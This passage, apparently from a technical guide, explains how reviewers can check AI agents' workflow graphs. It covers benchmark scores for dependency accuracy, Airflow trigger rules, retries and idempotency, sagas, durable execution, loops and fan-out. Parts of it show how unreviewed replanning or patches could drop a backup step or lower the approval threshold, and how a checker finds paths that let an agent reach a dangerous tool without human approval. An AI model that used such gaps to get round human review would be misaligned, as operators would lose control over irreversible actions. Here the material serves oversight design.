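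Suppose the reference is the account-closing graph, which has six steps and six arrows, and a model omits the manager's approval and draws an arrow from refund straight to delete. All five of its steps are correct, so node precision is 5/5, recall is 5/6 and F1 is 0.91. Four of its five arrows are correct, so edge precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73. Edge F1 is lower because the omission removes two correct arrows and adds a wrong one.

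*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced two other scores as part of WorFBench, a test of how well models turn tasks into plans. Both scores start by matching the model's steps to the reference steps with the most similar wording.

The chain score uses only the order in which the model lists its steps. A program numbers the reference steps in an order that the reference graph permits, then finds the longest series of steps in the model's list whose numbers increase (the longest increasing subsequence). If this series has l steps, precision is l divided by the number of steps in the model's plan, recall is l divided by the number in the reference, and the score is their F1. Since a graph can permit several orders, the program tries up to 20 and keeps the best result.

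The graph score also takes the arrows into account. The program looks for the largest set of matched steps in which any two steps have the same arrow between them in both graphs, or no arrow in either. These steps and their arrows form the largest common induced subgraph, and its number of steps replaces l in the formulas.

The table shows all four scores for three faulty versions of the account-closing plan, assuming that the model lists its steps in a permitted order.

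| The model's mistake | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Chain score | Graph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an arrow from export to refund | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Omits the arrow from export to delete | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Omits the approval step | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The chain score doesn't detect a wrong arrow if the list is in order. The graph score does, but it doesn't distinguish an added arrow from an omitted one. With either error, the graphs agree on five of the six steps once the program leaves out the export step.

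### The cost of a needless arrow and of a missing one

The unnecessary arrow from export to refund only slows the job, from 17 minutes to 23, because it makes all six steps run one after another.

If the arrow from export to delete is missing, delete waits only for the approval and starts at minute 15. The export starts at minute 2 and normally takes six minutes, so it finishes well before the deletion. The job still takes 17 minutes, and a test run passes. But if a customer has so much data that the export takes longer than 13 minutes, the agent erases the record while still copying it, and the company loses data. A tester could expose the fault by slowing the export down, but a reviewer can find it without running anything, by asking what delete has to wait for.

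If a missing arrow does h times as much harm as a needless one, a plan should keep any arrow whose probability of being needed is at least 1/(1 + h). Li and colleagues' threshold of one third, for graphs reconstructed from logs, therefore fits a case where a missing arrow is twice as harmful. If a missing arrow is a hundred times as harmful, which is plausible for an irreversible deletion, even an arrow with a 1% chance of being needed is worth keeping.

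### How scores respond to known damage

*WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores themselves. The work grew out of more than two years of running LLexus, a system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows for handling technical incidents. An engineer reviews each workflow before use. But rerunning the system, switching to a newer model or editing a prompt often produces a different workflow, and someone has to decide whether it is as good as the approved one. Engineers can't compare them all by hand, so a reliable score would be useful.

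The researchers took 4,973 workflows from WorFBench's training data and had language models remove, merge or reword 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps in each. Removing steps lowered the graph score almost in proportion to the share removed, from 0.90 at 10% to 0.76 at 30% and 0.61 at 50%. Merging steps lowered it further, to 0.45 at 50%.

Rewording half the steps lowered the average score from 1 to 0.85, because the program no longer recognised some of them. The score should have stayed at 1, since the steps and arrows were still the same. It fell below 1 for 59% of the workflows, and the lowest score was 0.27.

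BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, had a different fault. It rose from 0.68 to 0.72 even though the share of missing steps increased from 30% to 50%. Kanda and colleagues used it to compare only as many steps as the shorter plan contained, so cutting more steps also removed some of the worst mismatches from the comparison.

These averages are a poor guide to whether an individual plan is faulty. If a team investigated every workflow with a graph score below 0.75, it would miss 42% of those that had lost 30% of their steps. It would also get false alarms from about a fifth of the workflows with half their steps reworded. Raising the threshold would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms.

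The experiment did not test wrong arrows as a kind of damage, and most of the workflows were simple chains with no parallel steps. A reviewer therefore can't use its results to predict the graph score when a dangerous arrow is missing. For a small graph, the reviewer can calculate the score directly, as in the table above.

### WorFBench and the gap between lists and graphs

WorFBench has 2,146 test tasks, including function calls, reasoning problems, chores in a simulated home and everyday how-to tasks. Plans average about four steps. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 67.3 out of 100 for chains and 52.5 for graphs, and every other model also scored lower for graphs than for chains. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 51.6 for graphs, no better than GPT-4. In one example, it found the right steps but made some of them depend on another step that could have run in parallel with them.

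The 15-point gap overstates how much harder arrows are than lists. A plan with a perfect list and one wrong arrow gets full marks for its chain but not for its graph, so some gap is built into the scores. Wrong steps also lower the graph score. When Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct steps and asked only for the arrows, its graph score rose from 52.5 to 74.6, so it still lost just over half as many points as before. GPT-4 also scored higher on reasoning problems (84.2) than on how-to tasks (59.4), where the order depends more on knowledge of the world.

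Training on similar plans raised the score of a small model, Qwen-2-7B, from 43.7 to 70.4 on the kinds of task it had trained on. But on database tasks, which were new to it, the trained model scored 48.7, below GPT-4's 54.4.

The reference graphs also have weaknesses. GPT-4 drew their arrows, and a program then discarded any graph in which an arrow pointed from a later step in the list to an earlier one. This filter can't detect a missing arrow or an unnecessary one that points forward. The five volunteers who checked the test set had to find those errors themselves.

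### GPT-4o with an automatic checker

TaskBench (2023) is another collection of requests with reference graphs. It covers three sets of tools: AI models from the Hugging Face platform, multimedia programs, and everyday services such as web search and shopping. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) used these three sets and UltraTool, which has more tools, to train and test a program that checks plans. They used 3,000 requests from each of the four sets for training and 500 for testing.

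The checker is a graph neural network, a kind of model that passes information along the arrows of a graph. Hao and colleagues trained it on reference plans that they had damaged by swapping tools and dropping or merging steps. The checker scores the whole plan and estimates the risk of error at each step and arrow. If the score is too low, the language model that wrote the plan may edit the risky steps and arrows, and the system keeps the new version only if it scores higher.

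The table shows results for plans that GPT-4o wrote in one go, before and after this correction. The last column gives the share of plans whose steps and arrows all matched the reference.

| Tools | Node F1 | Link F1 | Whole plan matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 79.6 → 82.8 | 55.3 → 60.7 | 34.2% → 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 85.9 → 88.1 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.6% → 58.6% |
| Everyday services | 97.1 → 97.5 | 84.2 → 87.5 | 72.8% → 78.8% |
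| UltraTool | 73.1 → 76.9 | 46.4 → 52.8 | 36.8% → 42.8% |

Much of the difference between the node and link columns again comes from wrong steps, because an arrow can match only if the steps at both ends match. For the Hugging Face tools, about 80% of GPT-4o's steps were right. If the errors fell at random, about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the arrows would have two correct ends. GPT-4o scored 55 on links, so by this rough calculation it correctly drew nearly nine in ten of those arrows. The proportion is almost the same for the other three sets.

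Asking GPT-4o to revise its plan without the checker's help made the arrows less accurate on three of the four sets. For everyday services, link F1 fell from 84.2 to 60.1. A simpler program that compared each arrow with a list of permitted connections between tools scored a link F1 of 53.9 on UltraTool, slightly better than the neural network.

The neural network estimates risks only for arrows that are already in the plan, and the language model can respond only by replacing a tool or inserting a new step along an arrow. In the account-closing job, if export and delete are both present but the arrow between them is missing, the network can't flag the omission, and neither edit would simply add the arrow.

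### More recent models

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, October 2026) reports the closest test of newer models. It uses 2,417 questions that take two to four linked facts to answer, rather than agent plans. Each step is a smaller question, and an arrow means that one answer is needed to find another, so all the arrows are data edges.

In one part of the test, the models received the correct steps and had to draw the arrows. In another, they had to work out the steps as well.

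| Model | Edge F1, steps given | All arrows right, steps given | Arrows recovered, steps not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.99 | 98.6% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 96.7% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 77.8% | 61% |

When given the steps, the two newer models made almost no mistakes. Without them, GPT-5's most common failure was finding the right steps but joining them wrongly, which happened on 17.5% of the questions. Claude recovered 92% of the arrows on two-step questions but 81% on four-step ones. The last column measures only recall, so needless arrows don't lower the score.

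These figures probably overstate how well the models would plan agents' work. Llama-3.1-70B also took the WorFBench test, and its graph score was only 68.0 even with the correct steps. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that arrows between linked questions are easier to draw than those in WorFBench. The earlier figures also come from small graphs. For *ComfyUI-R1*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,917 workflows that people had built for making and editing images and video, and these averaged 21 steps. A model with an independent 99% chance of drawing each arrow correctly would get 20 arrows all right only 82% of the time.

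Checks on a graph's form would have caught few of the mistakes. When Liu, Fu and Wu gave Llama-3.1-70B the steps, 96.3% of its graphs had no cycles, no arrows to steps that didn't exist and no steps cut off from the final answer. About one in five of these valid graphs still had wrong arrows.

How a prompt presents the task can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-8B copied the pattern of an example in its instructions so closely that 47% of its graphs were disconnected. A different format raised its edge F1 from 0.81 to about 0.92. Developers who change the planner's prompt should therefore retest the dependencies it draws, even if the model stays the same.

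GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025. Newer models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 may well do better, but there appears to be no comparable test of them. There also appears to be no separate measurement of how often recent models omit control edges, such as the arrow from approve to delete. Accuracy on data edges is weak evidence of accuracy on control edges, because a step's inputs don't show which control edges it needs.

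### When a different graph is also right

A reference graph may be only one of several correct answers. For example, a redundant arrow from refund to delete would leave the order of the account-closing steps unchanged, but it would lower edge F1 to 0.92 and the graph score to 0.83, the same scores as for the arrow that adds six minutes. A plan that combined fetch and export in one tool call could also be right, but it would score lower on both steps and arrows.

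One remedy is to compare which steps must come before which, whether a single arrow or a chain of arrows connects them. *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores graphs this way. The account-closing graph puts 13 pairs of steps in a fixed order, and the redundant arrow doesn't change them, so the score stays at 1. The needless arrow from export to refund adds two pairs to the 13, so recall is 13/13 and precision is 13/15. Without the arrow from export to delete, only 11 pairs remain, so recall is 11/13 and precision is 11/11.

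A reviewer learns more from these two numbers reported separately than from F1. Low recall means the model's graph permits an order that the reference forbids, while low precision means it imposes waits that the reference does not require. Suppose a model made both mistakes, adding export → refund and omitting export → delete. Its edge F1 would be 0.83, lower than for either mistake alone, but its recall on ordered pairs would be perfect, because the export would come before the refund, the refund before the approval and the approval before the deletion. The plan would be slow but would keep the data safe.

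Xu and colleagues used the method to measure consistency rather than correctness. They compared workflows generated from 1,255 requests with those generated from altered versions of the same requests. With AFlow, the search method of Zhang and colleagues, the average similarity of steps and order was 0.60 when the wording stayed the same and 0.49 after paraphrasing. With ScoreFlow, which writes a new workflow for each request, the averages were 0.81 and 0.73. Some of the different workflows may have been equally good, but a reviewer who has approved the graph for one request can't assume that a paraphrase of that request will produce the same graph.

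Other benchmarks run the workflow instead of comparing it with a reference graph. *FlowBench*, the test in *FlowMind* (2026), counts a workflow as correct if its outputs match the expected answers, whatever its structure. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with 237 test cases for workflows on Dify, a workflow-building platform. Volunteers also checked that each instruction was clear enough for someone to rebuild the key steps and main functions from it, which made the tasks less open to interpretation.

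The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced a valid workflow for 80% of the instructions and correct results in 60% of the test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got about 48% and 47% of the cases right. The faults included arrows to steps that didn't exist, isolated steps, and steps that used results from later ones. Zhong and colleagues don't give a separate score for arrows, so it's unclear how much of the failure was due to dependencies.

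A test that runs the workflow will pass every correct alternative, but it can also pass a graph that is missing a control edge. *Chat2Workflow* has three test cases for each instruction. If the account-closing job also had three, and the export took six minutes in each, the plan without the arrow from export to delete would pass them all. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of methods for improving agents' workflows, recommends judging the graph and the outcome separately where possible. For the account-closing job, that would mean running the plan and also checking that its arrows put both export and approve before delete.

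## What does the graph say will happen when a step fails?

Under the waits-for-all reading, a failed step blocks every step that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and all the others can still run. The table shows this for the account-closing graph.

| Step that fails | Steps it blocks | Steps that can still run, or already have |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | All five others | None |
| Export | Delete, confirm | Fetch, refund, approve |
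| Refund | Approve, delete, confirm | Fetch, export |
| Approve | Delete, confirm | Fetch, export, refund |
| Delete | Confirm | Fetch, export, refund, approve |
| Confirm | None | All five others |

If the export fails, for example, the agent still books the refund and the manager still approves the closure, but the account stays open. No data is lost, though someone has to deal with the refund.

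Whenever a run stops, everything the completed steps depend on is also complete. This graph therefore allows only nine possible sets of completed steps, counting the empty set and the complete job, while six steps without arrows would allow 2⁶ = 64. A reviewer can check whether the company could accept each of the other seven, including one in which the record is gone and nobody has told the customer.

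All this assumes that a step must succeed before the next can start, and that a refusal counts as a failure. But a manager who clicks "no" has completed the approval step, and if that step only returns the answer, the engine may go on to the deletion. To prevent this, the developer has to make the step fail on a refusal or add a branch that skips the deletion, and the arrow from approve to delete doesn't show whether the developer has done either.

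### Airflow's trigger rules

By default, an Airflow step runs only when all the steps with arrows into it have succeeded, according to Apache Airflow's *DAGs*. The step's trigger rule setting can change this. *Apache Airflow® trigger rules*, a guide from Astronomer, which sells hosted Airflow, describes 13 rules. The table applies six of them to the delete step.

| Rule on delete | When delete runs |
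|---|---|
| all_success (default) | When export and approve have both succeeded |
| none_failed | When each has either succeeded or been skipped |
| all_done | When both have ended, whatever the result |
| one_success | As soon as either has succeeded |
| one_failed | As soon as either has failed |
| always | As soon as the run starts |

With one_success, the agent would erase the record at minute 8, when the export ends, seven minutes before the manager answers. With all_done, it would erase the record even after a refusal. The arrows are the same under every rule. Elsewhere, one_failed suits a step that alerts an engineer, and all_done suits one that shuts down a temporary server.

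Rules on different steps can also interact. Suppose the export skips itself because the customer has no stored data, and the approval fails because the manager refuses. Under the default rule, delete doesn't run, but Airflow marks it as "skipped" if the skip came first and as "upstream_failed" if the failure came first. If confirm has the rule none_failed, it runs when delete is marked "skipped" but not when it is marked "upstream_failed". The customer may therefore get a message about a closure that never happened, depending on whether the export or the approval ended first.

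Another setting, fail_fast, applies to the whole graph. When it is on and any step fails, Airflow immediately marks the running steps as failed and the waiting ones as skipped, apart from clean-up steps. A failed export would then also stop the approval, although no arrow connects the two.

Written descriptions of the rules can be wrong too. DataCerealz, a user of Airflow 3.1.1, reported that a step with the rule all_done_min_one_success did not run after one predecessor succeeded and the other was skipped, although the release notes said it would. Astronomer's guide describes the behaviour the user saw.

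Sometimes no preset rule fits, for example when a report should go ahead if at least 35 of 40 data sources respond. In a draft proposal for Airflow, shahar (2026) lists what developers do instead. Some add an extra branching step. Some let the later step start and check the earlier results, which hides the condition inside the step's code. Others choose a rule that is too strict or too loose, and teams discover the consequences "in production, not in code review". The proposal would let developers write the condition as a count next to the step, where reviewers could read it, although shahar concedes that a long expression is harder to read than a named rule.

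### Retries and lost replies

An engine can also run a failed step again. In Airflow, steps can inherit the number of retries. If a developer writes "retries: 2" at the top of the file, it applies to every step that doesn't set its own value, including the refund. Developers can also attach code that decides whether and when to retry, according to the release notes in Apache Airflow's *pypi apache-airflow 3.3.0*. A reviewer then has to read that code instead of only checking a number.

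Retries and time limits determine how long a job can take. Suppose each automatic step may run for twice its usual time and has two retries, making three attempts in all, and the manager has an hour to answer. Fetch, refund, delete and confirm normally take 7 minutes in total, so they can take up to 7 × 2 × 3 = 42 minutes. With the manager's hour, a job that usually takes 17 minutes can take 102 minutes, plus any pauses between attempts.

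Retrying the refund can cost money. Suppose the agent sends the request and the payment service books the refund, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The engine can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the service, so it tries again, and the customer receives the money twice.

A step is safe to retry if it is idempotent, which Astronomer's *dag best practices* defines as having the same effect whether it runs once or several times with the same input. Fetch is idempotent because it only reads. Export is too, if each attempt overwrites the same file. Apache Airflow's *Best Practices* adds that a step should never leave incomplete results, such as half a file that a later step might process as if it were complete. Running delete twice leaves the same state as running it once, but the second attempt may return a "record not found" error. Unless the developer treats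 this error as success, the engine reports a failed deletion and never sends the confirmation.

Refund and confirm are not idempotent by themselves. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with the request. The payment service stores the key with the booking. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result without paying again. Scale AI gives similar advice to agent developers, with the example of a welcome email that a retry would send again.

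The key must stay the same across attempts. If the refund step generates a random key each time it starts, every retry looks like a new refund. A key made from the customer's closure request number avoids this, even if somebody restarts the whole job. The arrows show none of this, so a reviewer has to look at the arguments of the call and check that the service issues only one refund per key.

### Reversing steps that have already finished

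If the manager refuses, retrying won't help because nothing is broken, and the refund has already gone out for an account that will stay open. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, addressed a similar problem in databases, where long transactions held resources and delayed shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that either all of them complete or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. If steps T₁ to Tⱼ have finished and the job can't continue, the system runs their compensating steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁. Engineers now use the same idea for jobs that span several services, such as the trip booking in *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*.

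If the closure is refused, the compensating steps would be to take back the refund and erase the exported copy. The fetch step needs no compensating step. In a graph with parallel branches, reversing the arrows between the finished steps gives the permitted order for undoing them, so the agent could take back the refund and erase the copy at the same time.

Compensation can't undo what happened before it ran. The customer can see the refund for up to ten minutes before the manager answers, and may already have spent it. Taking the money back can also fail, so the compensating step needs retries and its own key. It may be better to calculate the refund first, show the amount to the manager, and book it only after approval, so that a refusal leaves no payment to reverse.

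Deletion has no compensating step. The exported copy might help to rebuild the record, but only if it contains everything the company needs. A graph could mark this point of no return by naming a compensating step for every step that changes something, or stating "none". A program could then check two things for each step marked "none":

- Every other step comes either before it or after it in the order the arrows set.
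- Every step after it is safe to retry until it succeeds.

The account-closing graph passes the first check, because fetch, export, refund and approve all come before delete, and confirm comes after. It passes the second if the confirmation message carries a key. If the arrow to delete from either export or approve were missing, that step would have no fixed order relative to the deletion, and the graph would fail the first check. Checks for cycles and missing fields would not catch either fault. The method raises some false alarms over harmless parallel steps, such as writing a log, and it works only if somebody has marked the deletion correctly.

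### Recovery after the engine crashes

The engine itself can crash in the middle of a run. Durable execution means keeping a permanent record of which steps have finished, so that the run can continue where it stopped. In Temporal, a widely used durable execution engine, developers write the workflow as ordinary code. They put anything that touches the outside world, such as a database query or a model call, in a separate unit called an activity. Temporal logs each activity and its result in an event history.

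Suppose the server crashes at minute 9 of the account closure, while the manager is deciding. Recovery works as follows:

1. Temporal starts the workflow code again from the beginning.
2. When the code requests fetch, export and refund, Temporal supplies their recorded results without running them again.
3. The code reaches the approval, finds no recorded answer, and goes back to waiting.
4. Once the manager answers, the remaining steps run for real.

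According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, the result is identical to that of a run that never crashed. The refund still needs its key, because Temporal runs the activity again if the crash comes after the payment service has booked the refund but before the result is in the history.

Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning it requests the same activities in the same order given the same input and history. Temporal's example is code that checks the local clock and does one thing before noon and another after. If it starts in the morning and replays in the afternoon, its requests no longer match the history, and Temporal stops with an error. A model call placed directly in the workflow code would cause the same problem, because the model might choose the export the first time and the refund on replay. If the call is an activity instead, it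 runs once and replay reuses the recorded choice. Mistral AI's *Workflows* describes the same rule for the company's own product.

Determinism in this sense ensures only that a replay after a crash follows the path the run has already taken. Temporal (2025) stresses that an agent's path can still change on every run, since the model's answers can change. A reviewer therefore can't tell which tools the model will choose from the fact that a workflow is deterministic.

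The comparison with the history is also limited, because it covers the type and identifier of each activity but not the arguments. If a developer swaps two steps in the code while a run is waiting, the next replay fails. If the developer changes which customer number the code passes to the delete step, replay raises no error, and the deletion uses the new number. Temporal recommends tying each running job to the version of the code it started with, which would prevent this. For jobs that wait days for an approval, a reviewer should check that the team follows this recommendation.

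### Graph Harness

Wei's proposal for replacing agent loops with graphs, published in April 2026 under the name Graph Harness, includes a procedure for failures. It assigns the work to three layers. A planner, which may be a language model, writes the graph. A runtime executes it and can't change its steps or arrows. A recovery layer diagnoses failures and chooses a response. It keeps the history of failures away from the steps themselves, so that earlier errors don't affect a model's later reasoning. The responses form a ladder:

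1. Retry the step, which suits passing faults such as a network timeout.
2. Patch the step's settings, for instance after an authorisation error or an output that breaks the step's contract (the written rules its output must meet).
3. Ask the planner for a new version of the graph.

The system must exhaust each level of recovery before it moves to the next. A counter on each step records whether the step has been retried or patched, and the software rejects a request for a new plan until every failed step has been through both.

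Wei based the case for strict limits on the survey of 70 agent projects. Loops commonly had no limit on recovery attempts, so an agent might repeat a failing approach forever or abandon a good plan after a temporary fault. Wei often saw endless recovery cycles in three of the four graph-based projects, but rarely in the seven built as state machines. This is weak evidence because the groups are tiny, Wei judged the cycles by reading code and bug reports without a formal measure, and Wei calls the choice of projects subjective.

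The design is still untested. A proposed experiment would run 50 tasks through seven systems, most of which add one feature to the previous system, to measure separately what patching and replanning contribute. Wei proves that a run ends if each step's retries are limited and every step and every wait for a person has a time limit. But the proof covers only one version of the plan, and Wei gives no number for how many versions may follow.

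The ladder is weak for steps that change the outside world. If the reply to the refund request is lost, the ladder prescribes a retry first, which could book the refund twice. Wei classifies steps by their side effects and gives riskier ones fewer retries, but even one retry could duplicate the refund, so it still needs its idempotency key.

Wei also expects the runtime to detect missing edges, because a step that starts too early will have incomplete inputs and produce an output that breaks its contract. That works for data edges but not for control edges, such as the one from approve to delete.

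The rules for alternative steps are also inconsistent. Wei excludes races in which the engine cancels the unfinished steps once one succeeds, because half-finished work would need compensation. Yet the permitted "any of" rule marks the other alternatives as skipped when one succeeds, even if they are already running.

### Does anyone review the new plan?

In Graph Harness, a new version has to pass automatic checks for cycles, unreachable steps, inconsistent joins and missing contracts, but no person has to approve it. An individual step does need human approval if its side effects exceed a set level, and the system cancels the step if nobody answers in time. LLMCompiler doesn't require human approval of its new plans either.

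Suppose the export keeps failing because the storage is full, and the planner writes a second version of the graph without that step: fetch, refund, approve, delete, confirm. The new graph has no cycle and every step is reachable, so it can pass. Someone may still have to approve the deletion, but Wei doesn't specify whether that person would learn that the new plan no longer saves a copy.

Patches can go unreviewed more easily than new plans. Wei's definition of a fixed plan covers only its steps and arrows. A patch may change a step's settings, which include its action, retry policy and side-effect level. Under this definition, a patch could point a step at a different tool, or lower the side-effect level that triggers human approval, without creating a new version of the plan.

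Sending every change back to a person would be slow and would leave the run half finished, perhaps with the refund already paid. A program could compare the new graph with the approved one and let some changes through. If the steps and their settings are the same and the new graph only adds arrows, the reviewer has already accepted every sequence it allows. The new graph should go back to a person if it adds or removes a step, changes a setting, or removes the required order between two steps. The version without the export would go back because it removes a step.

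Someone reviewing a second version of the graph also needs to know which steps of the first have already run. If the refund has gone out and the new graph also contains a refund step, only an idempotency key tied to the customer's request rather than the plan version prevents a second payment.

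## What can be reviewed when a workflow branches, loops or grows as it runs?

Unless something fails, every step in the account-closing graph runs exactly once. In many other workflows, the agent may go to a different step if a manager refuses, return to an earlier one if a refund is wrong, or repeat the whole job for each customer on a list. A reviewer can still read the steps and arrows before the run, but can't tell from them which steps will run or how many times.

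### Conditional branches

In the simplest departure from a fixed sequence, the workflow takes one of several branches depending on a decision or on data. *Workflow Patterns* (van der Aalst, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2003) calls this an exclusive choice. The paper catalogues such patterns and uses them to compare the commercial workflow products of the time, none of which supported every pattern.

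In LangGraph, a developer writes an exclusive choice as a conditional edge. When a step ends, LangChain explains, a routing function reads the shared data and returns the name of the next step, or several names if those steps should run in parallel. In the account-closing job, the function after approve could return "delete" if the manager agreed and "reverse refund" if not. The drawing would show both arrows but not the condition, so a function that mixed up the two answers would produce the same drawing.

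The arrows in the drawing also depend on what the developer has declared. According to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*, if the code doesn't list the routing function's possible results, LangGraph draws the edge as if it could lead to any step in the graph. When a step chooses its own successor through an object called Command, LangGraph draws the arrows that the developer has listed for that step, so an incomplete list would leave an arrow out.

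LangChain warns against giving one step both fixed and conditional arrows, because the agent can follow both. If a developer added the choice after the approve step but forgot to remove the old arrow to the delete step, a refusal would lead the agent to take back the refund and erase the record in the same round.

A graph with k independent two-way choices allows up to 2ᵏ different runs, which is 1,024 for ten choices and more than a million for twenty. If the ten choices come one after another, two test runs can cover every branch, one that takes "yes" at every choice and one that takes "no". The remaining 1,022 combinations go untested, and there are too many for a reviewer to read one by one.

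### Checking all the branches at once

A program can avoid listing the runs by ignoring the conditions and assuming that every branch can be taken. This is called over-approximation, because it covers every run that can happen and perhaps some that can't. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that does this for graphs from LangGraph and three other frameworks. To find out whether an agent can reach a dangerous tool without going through a person, the checker removes all the human steps from the graph and searches forward from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some path bypasses every human step. The search time grows in proportion to the number of steps and arrows, so ten more two-way choices add only a few dozen items to the search, even though they can multiply the number of runs by 1,024.

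If the graph contains every arrow the engine can follow and the search finds no such path, no run can take one. A drawing with arrows to every step is hard to read, but its extra arrows can only cause false alarms. It is therefore safer to check than a drawing with an arrow missing, which can hide a real path to the tool.

False alarms arise when two choices depend on the same fact. Suppose one choice sends business accounts to a manager for approval and lets private accounts skip that step. A later choice sends business accounts to a tool that erases company records, and sends private accounts to an ordinary deletion. The drawing has four paths, but only two can happen, because the account type is the same at both choices. The checker would still warn that the agent could erase company records without approval. The developer can remove the warning by making the choice once and drawing two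 separate branches from there to the end.

The same search would raise a false alarm on the original account-closing graph. It follows one path at a time, so it would report fetch → export → delete as a way to skip the manager's approval, even though delete waits for both the export and the approval. The warning would be correct on an engine that starts a step as soon as any one of the preceding steps finishes.

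### Loops that depend on a model

When a manager sends a refund back for correction, a person decides when the loop ends, but in agents' loops a model often decides. For example, an agent might use one model call to write the confirmation letter and a second to score it, then rewrite the letter until the score reaches 8 out of 10.

To check loops, Xavier and colleagues search backwards from the exits and report any reachable step from which no path leads to an exit. This would catch the example in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, in which step a leads to step b, b leads back to a, and nothing leads out. The letter loop would pass, because it has an arrow out, but whether a run ever takes that arrow depends on the scores. (Proving that a workflow with parallel branches can always finish requires a stronger property, soundness.)

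If each letter had an independent 80% chance of passing, only about one run in 3,000 would need more than five attempts. But the attempts may not be independent. If the scoring model rejects a letter because of something the writing model can't change, such as the customer's name, it may reject every version. LangChain recommends setting a limit on any loop that isn't guaranteed to meet its exit condition.

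LangGraph has such a limit, which counts super-steps, the rounds in which it runs steps. According to LangChain, the default was 25 before version 1.0.6, 10,000 from that version, and 10,007 since version 1.1.4. The letter loop takes two super-steps per attempt, so under the current default it could write about 5,000 letters before stopping. If each model call cost one cent, the total would be about $100 for one customer. A team that relied on the default of 25 and has since upgraded now has a limit about 400 times as high, even if it never changed its graph. Developers can also change the limit through an environment variable or when they start a run, so a reviewer has to ask which value will apply.

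When a run reaches the limit, LangGraph stops with an error but does not undo the completed steps. In this example, the record is already gone and the customer receives no letter. A better design counts the attempts in the workflow's own data and, after the third, follows an arrow to a person who writes the letter. The reviewer can then see in the graph what happens when the model never approves a letter.

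### Unrolling a loop

A loop with a limit can be turned into a DAG by copying its steps once for each permitted round, which is called unrolling. For the refund loop with a limit of three rounds, it works as follows:

1. Make three copies of refund and approve.
2. Draw a "yes" arrow from each approve to delete.
3. Draw a "no" arrow from the first approve to the second refund, and from the second approve to the third refund.
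4. Draw a "no" arrow from the third approve to a step that hands the case to a person.

Delete now needs the export and any one of the three approvals. The graph has no cycle, and the loop can end in only four ways, with approval in round one, two or three, or with three refusals. Each round takes 13 minutes, so the slowest successful closure takes 2 + 3 × 13 + 2 = 43 minutes.

Unrolling also makes repeated actions visible. This graph contains three refund bookings, so a reviewer can ask whether the agent reverses the wrong refund before booking the corrected one. If the idempotency key were made only from the closure request, the payment service would treat the corrected refund as a repeat and ignore it, so the key also needs the round number.

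The unrolled graph covers every run only if the engine enforces the same limit, because a check of three rounds gives no assurance about a fourth. AiiDA WorkGraph, an engine for scientific computing, can run a loop as nested copies of a graph, and its *Control flow in WorkGraph* gives a default limit of 100 nested calls. A drawing with 100 copies would be hard to read. A checker doesn't need the copies to find which steps a run can reach, since repeating the loop leads to no new steps, but it does need the limit to check total time, cost or the number of refunds.

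### One step in the drawing, 500 deletions

Fan-out is dynamic when the number of parallel copies of a step is determined only during the run. Van der Aalst and colleagues distinguish three patterns in which the next step starts only after all the copies finish.

| Pattern | When the number becomes known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | At design time | An order for hazardous material needs three authorisations |
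| 14 | During the run, before the first copy starts | A trip needs a booking for each flight, then an invoice |
| 15 | Only after some copies have started | 100 computers arrive in an unknown number of deliveries |

In pattern 12, no later task waits for the copies to finish. Camunda, which makes a process engine, still uses the numbering and cites pattern 14 in its current documentation for tasks that run once per list item.

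Apache Airflow's *Dynamic Task Mapping* explains that a developer calls the `expand` function on a step and gives it a list, which an earlier step may have produced. Just before the step runs, the scheduler creates one copy of it for each item in the list. In LangGraph, a routing function returns a list of `Send` objects, each of which names a step and carries the input for one copy. All the copies run in parallel in the same super-step.

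Suppose an agent searches a database for customers who have asked to leave, and a step called "close account" runs once for each customer it finds. The drawing shows one such step whether the search returns two customers or 500. If a mistake in the search returns 500 customers who never asked to leave, the agent closes 500 accounts under an approval the reviewer may have given expecting two. LangGraph's limit wouldn't help, because 500 parallel copies of a step count as one super-step.

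The position of the manager's approval also determines how many decisions the manager has to make. One approval before the fan-out covers all 500 accounts, but if the approval is among the repeated steps, the manager has 500 decisions to make, which would take 83 hours at ten minutes each. Apache Airflow lets developers map a whole group of steps, so that each customer's deletion depends only on that customer's export and approval. If they map the steps separately, each deletion waits for all the customers' exports, and one failed export can hold up every deletion.

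A declared cap limits what the reviewer is agreeing to.

| Written into the workflow | What the approval covers | If the list has 500 names |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Any number of deletions | 500 deletions |
| Airflow's default cap of 1,024 | Up to 1,024 deletions | 500 deletions |
| A cap of 20 | Up to 20 deletions, of any customers | No deletions, because the run stops first |
| A pause for a person to approve the finished list | The customers on that list | 500 deletions if the person accepts the list |

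Airflow's cap is a setting called max_map_length. If a step returns a longer list, that step fails and the mapped copies never start. The setting belongs to the whole installation, so lowering it to 20 would restrict every other workflow as well. For a single job, it is simpler to have the step that builds the list fail if the list is too long. In LangGraph, the check can go into the routing function:

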